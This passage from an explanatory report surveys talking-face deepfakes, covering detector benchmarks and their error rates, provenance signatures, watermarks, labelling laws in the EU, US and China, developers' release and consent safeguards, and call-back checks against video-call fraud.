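Newer detectors often adapt CLIP, a large network trained on pictures and their captions, to detect fakes. Researchers hope this broad training will help the detectors recognize fakes from generators that weren't included in the training data.

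### A good average can hide a poor detector

Researchers usually report the AUC, calculated here from a detector's scores instead of viewers' ratings. Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real videos score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The fake has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs of one fake and one real video, so the AUC is 89%.

The detector's user has to choose a threshold, the score above which it flags a video as fake. A threshold of 0.75 catches two of the three fakes and wrongly flags no real videos. Lowering it to 0.3 catches the third fake but also flags a real video. Researchers therefore also report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. They set the threshold so that a small percentage of real videos, such as 1% or 0.1%, exceed it, then measure the percentage of fakes that do.

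*TalkingHeadBench* generated nearly 8,000 clips and discarded about 63% of them, including any that four existing detectors all rated at least 90% likely to be fake. The remaining 2,994 fakes are therefore harder to detect than typical output, though someone trying to deceive people would also pick the best clips. The paper then trained seven detectors on part of the collection. HiFi-Net had an AUC of 81% on clips from the generator EMOPortraits, but caught only 3% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

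TALL did best overall. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 99% of fakes on average when the generators were familiar and the people were new. Its average fell to 93% on unfamiliar generators, and to 87% when both the generator and the people were new.

EMOPortraits, which was designed to copy strong expressions from a video, was the hardest generator to detect. Averaged over all detectors and tests, the detection rate was 44% for its clips and between 60% and 69% for each of the other five main generators. The generators differ in many ways besides emotion, so these rates don't show that emotion makes a fake harder to detect. Maps of what influenced the detector TALL's decisions showed that it often relied on the background or the area around the head in EMOPortraits clips, and misclassified some of them as a result.

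### Seventeen detectors and eight generators

In *Fair Talking-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test that includes EDTalk. They collected 2,964 real videos and chose the same number of portraits of other people. They paired each portrait with a recording from a TED talk and ran every pair through eight systems: EDTalk, SadTalker, FLOAT, Hallo, Ditto, AniPortrait, JoyVASA and Sonic. This produced 23,712 fakes, for a total of 26,676 videos. The real and fake sets are each balanced across four racial groups, two genders and six age groups.

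The researchers first tested 17 existing detectors without further training. Most had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection made up mainly of face swaps and similar manipulations. Fifteen had AUCs below 72%, and six were below 50%, which means they tended to give real videos higher fake scores than the fakes. The lip-focused detectors did poorly, with AUCs of 59.56% for LipForensics and 46.51% for LipFD.

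The best result, 81.04%, came from SBI, a fairly small network that learns from artificial blending edges. Its developers create training examples by blending a real picture with a slightly altered copy of itself. SBI did best even though most of the faces in the test had no blending edges. Wu and colleagues suggest that the variety of its training examples keeps SBI from relying on the flaws of any one manipulation method.

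Accuracy is a particularly bad measure here because eight of every nine videos were fake. A program that called everything fake would have been right 88.9% of the time. TALL had the highest accuracy of all 17 detectors, 88.54%, but the lowest AUC, 35.75%.

Four of the detectors were then trained on 4,743 of the new videos, about half of them real. The table shows their results on videos of people who weren't in the training set.

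| Detector | AUC before training | AUC after training | Fakes caught at 1% false alarms | Fakes caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception (texture) | 59.74% | 99.98% | 99.53% | 98.53% |
| FTCN (movement) | 64.72% | 99.54% | 90.00% | 37.03% |
| TALL (thumbnails) | 35.75% | 99.92% | 97.11% | 89.99% |
| Adapter (based on CLIP) | 59.74% | 99.99% | 99.91% | 97.75% |

After training, even Xception, the oldest design, was nearly perfect, so the training examples evidently mattered more than the type of detector. The similar AUCs also don't show how much the detectors differ in practice. FTCN, for example, missed most of the fakes at the strictest setting.

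The balance of the training set mattered too. When Adapter trained on the same number of videos with an uneven mix of people, its detection rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.75% to 79.88%, while its AUC hardly changed. Even with balanced training, FTCN caught 43% of the fakes that showed men and 31% of those that showed women at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 89% of both.

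Changing the language of the speech made a larger difference. Wu and colleagues generated fakes from the same portraits as in the English test, but with Chinese or Spanish speech. The four detectors, which had been trained on English, had AUCs of 86% to 97% on the Chinese fakes and 81% to 89% on the Spanish ones. These detectors analyse only the picture, so the drop probably comes from unfamiliar mouth movements, although the recordings may have differed in other ways.

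Detectors also had more trouble with FLOAT, which uses flow matching, than with most of the diffusion systems. When FLOAT's videos were missing from the training set, Adapter's detection rate at a 0.1% false alarm rate fell below 85%. It stayed above 85% when any other generator's videos were missing.

### Why half the alarms can be false

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the videos it flags, just as human viewers can. Suppose a detector catches 97.75% of fakes and wrongly flags one in every thousand real videos. If a million videos include 1,000 fakes, it will catch about 978 of them and wrongly flag 999 real videos, so slightly more than half of the videos it flags will be real.

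In general, if a share $p$ of the videos is fake, the detector catches a share $H$ of the fakes and wrongly flags a share $F$ of the real videos, then the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}.$$

Here, the share of Adapter's alarms that are correct is $0.0009775 / (0.0009775 + 0.000999) = 49\%$. With FTCN's detection rate, it would be 27%. But if half the suspicious clips a fact-checker receives are fake, 99.9% of Adapter's alarms would be correct. A detector can therefore be very useful to a fact-checker but a poor basis for removing videos automatically.

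The 0.1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because the test set contains only 291 real videos. Since 0.1% of 291 is less than one video, the threshold had to be set high enough that no real video in the test exceeded it. A detector with no false alarms on 291 real videos could still have a true rate of about 1%. At that rate, the million videos would produce 9,990 false alarms, and only 9% of all alarms would be correct.

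### When the real and fake videos show the same people

In the main test, no one appeared in both the real and the fake videos. Wu and colleagues therefore made new fakes from pictures and speech of people in HDTF, one of the three collections that supplied the real videos, so that each fake had a real counterpart with the same face and voice. The AUCs of the four trained detectors fell to between 39% and 58%, even for people whose real videos had been in the training set.

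A controlled comparison makes it unlikely that the change of footage caused this. Its two tests used the same real videos, recordings and generators, and differed only in the portraits.

| Detector | AUC, different people | AUC, same people | AUC, 126 new participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 99.95% | 46.24% | 45.36% |
| FTCN | 97.97% | 42.20% | 37.78% |
| TALL | 99.91% | 46.44% | 45.92% |
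| Adapter | 98.54% | 54.54% | 50.19% |

The last column comes from a replication that used videos from outside the original collections. The researchers recorded 126 volunteers in three situations each, which gave 378 real videos, and generated 3,024 fakes of the same people. The detectors again did no better than guessing.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the detectors had partly learned to rely on a person's identity instead of signs that the face was generated. Results from a face-recognition network support this explanation. It placed the real and fake faces of the main test in separate groups but mixed them in the same-person test. However, the detectors can't simply have memorised individuals, because nobody in the main test set had appeared in training. They must have learned something the fakes' portraits had in common. Those portraits all came from FFHQ, a collection of high-quality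 photographs, while the real faces came from video. Switching to portraits of the same people also changed the source of the picture, the camera and the background, so the test can't separate the effect of a person's identity from that of the look of an FFHQ photograph.

Matching the sources reduced the statistical distance between real and fake faces by 73% but barely changed the distance between their backgrounds, which suggests that the background wasn't the main difference. The face measurement also covers pose, expression and picture quality, so it doesn't settle the question either.

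Whichever shortcut the detectors used, it would fail in an ordinary impersonation. In the same-person test, Adapter caught only 0.26% of the fakes at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. At those rates, it would raise about three correct alarms and 999 false ones across the million videos.

### Skin colour and EDTalk

*PulseGuard* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) suggests that detectors can recognise a generated talking face without this shortcut. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, and software can measure the change in ordinary video. A face swap may preserve some of this signal from the original footage, but a talking face made from a single portrait has no original footage to preserve it from. The study used a network designed to estimate a person's pulse, which turns 160 frames of a face into a sequence of 160 numbers. A small classifier then classifies the video from this sequence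 alone.

They tested it on talking faces from Celeb-DF++, which has real and fake videos of the same 59 celebrities, and kept the 18 celebrities in the test out of the training set. Across seven generators the AUC was 82.6%. For EDTalk it was 90.3%, and it fell only to 85.2% when the classifier was trained only on the other six generators. Results for individual generators ranged from 61.7% to 93.7%, so the method's performance depends heavily on how the fake was made.

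The classifier may be responding to how generators and video compression change colours over time, rather than to a heartbeat. Harraq and Aldwairi suggest this after finding that other ways of extracting a signal from the face worked about as well. They ruled out a simpler explanation, that the classifier was detecting differences in frame rate. The real videos ran at 30 frames a second and the fakes at 24 or 25, but converting everything to 30 raised the AUC slightly.

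Their results also cover DeepFakesON-Phys, an older detector that uses the pulse too. Its AUC was only 57.6% on these talking faces, compared with the 99.9% its developers reported on face swaps.

### New generators and videos in circulation

Software also has difficulty detecting videos from the whole-scene models that fooled many viewers in the DF26 experiment. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++. On Celeb-DF++, which contains face swaps as well as talking faces from EDTalk and other models, their AUCs ranged from 75.6% to 94.3%. On DF26, they ranged from 44.0% to 69.7%.

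However, software and people fail on different clips. Three of the detectors had AUCs of about 80% to 84% on the LTX clips that viewers couldn't tell from real ones. Each of those fakes starts from a frame of a real video and shows the same person and background, so these results are further evidence that a detector can work without information about whose face is fake.

The effect of retraining on newer fakes depended on which model generated them. After training on clips from one open model, HunyuanVideo, the best detector's average AUC rose from 76.0% to 82.3%, and its AUC exceeded 93% on three of the four commercial models. Training on clips from LTX instead lowered the average to 72.3%.

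Videos that circulate online are more varied than any of these collections. They come from unknown software, and platforms have often compressed them several times. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 45 hours of video from social media and TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. People had flagged the videos as possibly fake in 2024. They include face swaps, redrawn lips and entirely generated scenes. The researchers confirmed the labels by tracing original sources and consulting fact-checkers.

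| Detector | AUC on its original test videos | AUC on videos from 2024 | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 96% | 63% | 82% |
| FTCN | 87% | 50% | 71% |
| StyleFlow | 95% | 51% | 56% |

The best commercial video detector had an AUC of 79% and was right 78% of the time. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, because pairs of their analysts disagreed on only 6.6% of the videos they checked. The comparison favors the analysts because they could search for the original video and the detectors couldn't.

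A newer system has closed little of the gap. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), written by its developers, reports an AUC of 82.2% and an accuracy of 73.0% on 814 of these videos. The system matched the retrained GenConViT without training on these or similar videos.

Results on political videos are similar. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 173 videos that had spread on social media since 2018. The best academic detector had an AUC of 73.67%, and three commercial tools ranged from 44.74% to 77.98%. About four-fifths of the videos were fake, so calling every video fake would have been right more often than any of the three commercial tools.

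The highest AUC, 85.28%, came from GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It still misclassified 37% of the fakes as real. Lin and colleagues point out that paid models like it can look up current information online, so GPT-5 may have done well partly by finding reports about famous fakes. That would help a voter check a well-known clip, but there would be no such reports about a new clip sent to an employee.

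### Knowing the person, or testing the caller

A person-specific detector learns from genuine footage how someone moves while talking, then checks whether a new video supposedly showing that person fits, whereas a general detector has to judge a face it has never seen. *Talking Motion Signatures for Identity Recognition* (Samarskyi and Cech, 2026) studies these patterns of movement as a way to recognise people.

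For example, a politician might tend to raise their brows when they lift their head. If the correlation between the two movements is typically 0.7, give or take 0.1, in ten-second clips of real speeches, a new clip with a correlation of 0.1 is suspicious. EDTalk might fail this test because its head movements don't depend on the expression.

This approach avoids the problem in the same-person test because it compares the person only with themselves. But it needs plenty of genuine footage, which exists for a head of government and probably not for a student or an accountant. A person may also move differently when tired or angry. If someone has changed only the lips in real footage, the head and brows still move normally, so the detector would have to rely on the mouth.

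In a live video call, the person being called can test the caller by asking them to do something, which isn't possible with a recording. Mittal, Hegde and Memon proposed this method, called challenge-response, in *Gotcha* (2023). The caller might have to turn to one side or pass a hand in front of their face. Both are hard for systems that animate a single frontal portrait, which doesn't show the side of the head. Even a simple question might have exposed the recording in the Arup call.

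Such challenges will probably become less reliable. Large video models can already generate hands and turning bodies, and some now run in real time, so a request that exposes one system may not work on another. A person can also hang up and call back on a number they already have, which doesn't depend on recognising the fake.

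## What do laws, labels and developers' safeguards require and achieve?

A detector must estimate from the picture and sound whether a face is synthetic. Labels are easier for viewers, because the program that generates a video also adds evidence of where it came from. The EU and China now require such labels. They work when a video's maker is willing to label it, but a fraudster can choose a program that adds no label or remove the label afterwards.

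### Signed records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity maintains C2PA, a standard for storing a signed history in a media file. Suppose a commercial service generates the clip of the woman announcing the meeting. The service writes a record with the name of the program, the time and a statement that AI generated the video. It adds a hash, a short number calculated from the video that changes if anyone alters it. The service then signs the record with a private key that nobody else has and stores the signed record in the file.

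A viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It uses the service's public key to check the signature, and a certificate to check that the key belongs to that service.

Tiny numbers show how this works. Let a picture have three pixels with brightness 12, 40 and 33, and let the hash be the remainder when $1 \cdot 12 + 2 \cdot 40 + 3 \cdot 33 = 191$ is divided by 33, which is 26. The service signs by raising 26 to its secret power, 7, and again keeping the remainder:

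$$26^7 \bmod 33 = 5, \qquad 5^3 \bmod 33 = 26.$$

In the second calculation, anyone can check the signature, 5, by raising it to the public power, 3, to get the hash back. If the second pixel changes from 40 to 41, the hash becomes 28 and the check fails. Real keys are so long that nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one.

A valid record proves that the holder of the key signed this exact file, but not that the statements in the record are true. For example, a camera that signs its recordings would also sign a recording of a screen playing a fake.

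Signed records are easily broken or lost. Re-encoding a video changes the file, so the hash no longer matches even if the picture looks identical. Websites and messaging apps often re-encode uploads and discard the metadata, which removes the record. Editing software that supports C2PA can avoid these problems by signing a new record that refers to the old one. But anyone can delete a record on purpose, because it is stored separately from the picture.

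### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. In a simple version, the service has a secret pattern with a value of $+1$ or $-1$ for each pixel, and changes each pixel's brightness by a small amount $a$ in that direction. The detector subtracts the picture's average brightness, multiplies each pixel by its value in the pattern, and averages the results. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. In a marked one, the average is close to $a$. Measured against the variation expected by chance, the score is

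$$z = \frac{a\sqrt{n}}{\sigma},$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $\sigma$ the spread of their brightness.

EDTalk's pictures have 256 by 256 pixels, so $\sqrt{n} = 256$. If brightness has a spread of 20 levels and the watermark changes each pixel by one level, which few viewers would notice, $z$ is 12.8. A detector with a threshold of 5 would easily detect the watermark and would wrongly flag only about one unmarked picture in 3.5 million. But if heavy compression removes 80% of the pattern, $z$ falls to 2.6 and the detector misses it. Shifting the picture by a single pixel can also defeat this simple detector, because the pattern no longer lines up. Practical watermarks survive much more cropping and compression, but a determined editor may still remove them.

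A watermark shows that a picture contains a particular generator's pattern. It carries little or no information about the picture's history, and someone who learned the pattern could add it to real footage to make it look fake.

Providers can also store a fingerprint, or compact description, of each video they generate and compare suspicious clips with the stored fingerprints. This works even when a clip has lost its metadata, but it cannot identify videos made with anyone else's software.

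### What a missing label means

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 videos are synthetic, and 50 of those are meant to deceive. Honest makers label 900 of the other 950, while the deceivers label none. Of the 9,100 unlabelled videos, 50 (0.55%) are meant to deceive, compared with 0.50% of all 10,000. Synthetic videos are much rarer among the unlabelled videos than among all videos, but deceptive ones are slightly more common, so a missing label does not make a video more trustworthy.

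Signed records may be more useful for confirming that footage is real. A company could sign its executives' announcements, and a journalist could use a camera that signs each recording. The signature would make it harder for a politician to dismiss the journalist's recording as a deepfake, though it wouldn't help the many people whose phones don't sign recordings.

### Who the laws bind

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duty | Applies from |
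|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | providers and professional users | machine-readable marks; disclosure of deepfakes | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems |
| EU "nudification" ban | providers and professional users | no realistic intimate material without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, US | people who publish; platforms | no intimate images without consent; removal within 48 hours | May 2025; removal duty from May 2026 |
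| China's labelling measures | generation services, platforms and users | visible labels and metadata | 1 September 2025 |
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | users and suppliers of some tools | no unauthorised commercial use of a person's voice or likeness | July 2024 |

### The EU's labelling rules

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a provider, who supplies a system, must mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. A deployer, who uses the system, must disclose that any deepfake they make is artificial. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, this disclosure must be clear and appear by the time viewers first see the video. Works that are obviously artistic, satirical or fictional still need a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

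In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks required by Article 50. Deployers got no extension, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the other transparency rules starting on 2 August as planned. Many older reviews predate this change and give August 2026 as the deadline for everything in Article 50.

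A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), the code states that no single marking technique is good enough and calls for at least two layers where necessary. Under the code, providers should also offer a way to check whether a video came from AI. The law firm PLMJ lists signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark as the main options, with fingerprints only as a supplement. The code recommends building the watermark into the model, which should make it harder to leave out. Signatories promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

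For a company that sells a talking-face service, this means adding both a signed record and a watermark to every clip and giving outsiders a tool to read them. A customer who uses the service to animate a real person must also tell viewers that the clip is artificial. A clip of an invented face may not count as a deepfake, because the Act's definition covers content that resembles existing people, but the company must still mark it.

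These rules leave large gaps. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who makes a deepfake of a neighbour may have no duty to label it. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a generator from Article 50, and Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists open-source providers among the parties the final guidelines address. But the Act applies to systems supplied as part of a commercial activity, so a university laboratory that posts free research code may fall outside it. Anyone with the code can also delete a watermarking step that is separate from the generator.

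Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). National authorities supervise most systems, but the Commission's AI Office supervises those offered by the company that made the underlying general-purpose model and those built into the largest online platforms. The European Commission's August announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), reports more than 180 signatories to the code and a new complaint tool, but no enforcement case. It also warns that enforcement depends on member states giving their authorities enough resources.

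### The EU ban on "nudification"

The Digital Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers pictures, video and audio. A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to generate such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A user breaks the rule only by using a system to generate such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

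A system that animates only the head, as EDTalk does, is unlikely to produce such material by itself. Large video models that draw the whole body are more likely to, so their providers need safeguards such as filters on requests and on finished videos. Under the regulation, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, because a provider can do less about copies of an open-source model.

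As an exception, changing existing intimate material doesn't count as manipulation if the change neither exposes more of the body nor alters the sexual activity shown. The ban might therefore not cover software that only makes the person appear to speak, although the speech could humiliate the victim further. National laws on privacy and image rights could still apply.

### The United States, China and rights over a face

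The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime in the US to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made forgeries. The maximum prison term is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such material within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

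The Act doesn't require developers of talking-face software to label anything, and it wouldn't cover the Arup call or the Talarico advertisement, because neither was sexual. Its short deadline helps victims but can also cause mistakes. Platforms are legally protected when they remove material in good faith, and the Act gives the person who posted it no procedure for appeal, so a platform in doubt has reason to delete it.

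China's rules cover all kinds of synthetic media. A service that generates a talking face must put a visible label at the start of the video and near the player, and record its own name or code in the metadata. People who post the video must declare that it is synthetic. Platforms then check the metadata and apply one of three labels: synthetic if the metadata confirms it, possibly synthetic if only the user has declared it, and suspected if they find only traces of AI. Three labels are more informative than one, but the third depends on detectors, which produce false alarms.

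A user in China can ask for a version without the visible label after accepting responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a log for at least six months, which could help investigators trace a video even if someone later strips its metadata. Separate rules from 2023 require services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to get the consent of the person shown.

Other laws protect a person's likeness whether or not the video has a label. Tennessee's ELVIS Act lets people sue over unauthorised commercial use of their voice or likeness. It also covers suppliers of tools whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without permission. A general talking-face system probably falls outside that clause because it has many legitimate uses. In 2025 the Danish government proposed a broader right to demand the removal of realistic imitations of one's face or voice,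 with exceptions for satire and parody. Such rights are much more useful when the victim can identify the person or platform responsible than when the imitation comes from an anonymous fraudster abroad.

### What developers build in

Few talking-face researchers have built safeguards into their systems. A systematic review posted as a preprint in August 2026 searched six databases for work published from 2016 to 2025. The reviewers found 18,343 records, scored 322 full papers for quality and kept 92 studies. Eight of the 92 discussed ethics, and one included a technical safeguard, a watermark added after the video was generated. That study didn't test whether the watermark survived compression. None of the 92 had a procedure for obtaining consent.

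These counts may contain errors, because one reviewer classified all 92 studies and a colleague checked only 23 of them. The review also misdescribes VASA-1, a diffusion system, as using flow matching. More than half of the studies date from before 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act, so their systems could hardly have been designed to comply with it. A company can also later add a safeguard to its product that the paper didn't include. Even if the reviewers missed several cases, safeguards would still be rare.

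EDTalk isn't in that sample. In a short ethics statement at the end of the paper's appendix, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the system on social media. They offer its output to researchers who develop detectors, but describe no watermark or consent check.

Microsoft, by contrast, withheld VASA-1. In 2024 it said it had no plans to release a demo, a product or further implementation details until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly and within proper regulations. This prevented outsiders from running VASA-1, but within about a year Ditto's developers had released code for their own system, which also animates a portrait live.

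### Should developers release their systems?

Open release helps other researchers check a developer's claims. To assess VASA-1, the FLOAT team had only the demonstration videos that Microsoft had selected. Free code also lets small laboratories, independent film-makers and developers of assistive tools use technology they couldn't afford to build.

Detector training is a weaker argument for releasing a generator than it first appears, because developers can share generated clips instead, as EDTalk's ethics statement offers to do. But a fixed set of clips has limits. Wu and colleagues had to run the generators themselves to make matching fakes of their own volunteers.

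The main argument against release is that a developer can't undo it. Once a copy is on someone else's computer, the developer can't suspend the user's account, block a request or repair a faulty watermark, as it could on its own servers. A licence that forbids impersonation gives victims another legal argument, but it won't deter someone who is already committing fraud.

The harm a release adds depends on what is already available. One more system of ordinary quality adds little when several similar ones are free. There is more reason to restrict a system that is far more convincing than anything public, or much easier to use. Its developer could give vetted researchers access through a server, so that they can generate matched fakes for detector tests but can't copy the model. Running the server costs money, and the developer has to decide who counts as a researcher, but this arrangement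 preserves much of the scientific benefit.

### Consent checks

Commercial avatar services can check consent before they build an avatar. When a customer wants to make a custom avatar from footage of someone, HeyGen and Synthesia ask that person for a recorded or live statement of consent. The service can then compare the face and voice in the statement with those in the footage. Asking the person to say a randomly chosen phrase makes it harder to reuse an old recording, although a good enough live fake might still pass.

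Agreeing to become an avatar doesn't mean agreeing to everything the avatar will say. An employee might accept a training video but not a political message, so a service also needs to check scripts and let people withdraw consent. Consent is harder to check when a system can animate a person from a single portrait, because the customer needs no footage of the person and may never have met them.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, called for a mandatory consent request whenever a system depicts a real person. But in the Digital Omnibus, EU lawmakers expect a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent only from systems intended to generate intimate material.

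### Checks that don't depend on the face

Companies can protect themselves against a fake executive without deciding whether the video is real. An employee who receives an unusual payment request can end the call and ring the executive on a number from the company's own directory, rather than one given in the message or call. In the New York case, an employee who rang the fake lawyer on a number the fraudsters supplied would only have reached another member of the group.

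A second approver adds protection if that person checks the request independently, because someone who joins the same video call sees the same fake faces and may be fooled too. The company should also apply the rule to its most senior people and to requests marked confidential, since the Arup fraudsters relied on both rank and secrecy. A call to the real finance chief before any of the transfers could have exposed that fraud.

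Families can use a similar check. In December 2024, the FBI advised people to agree on a secret word with their relatives. A caller who has copied only a face and voice wouldn't know it. Frightened people may forget to ask for the word, and a criminal who has taken over a relative's phone could answer a call to the correct number. But neither check depends on spotting flaws in the picture, so neither becomes weaker as generated faces improve.
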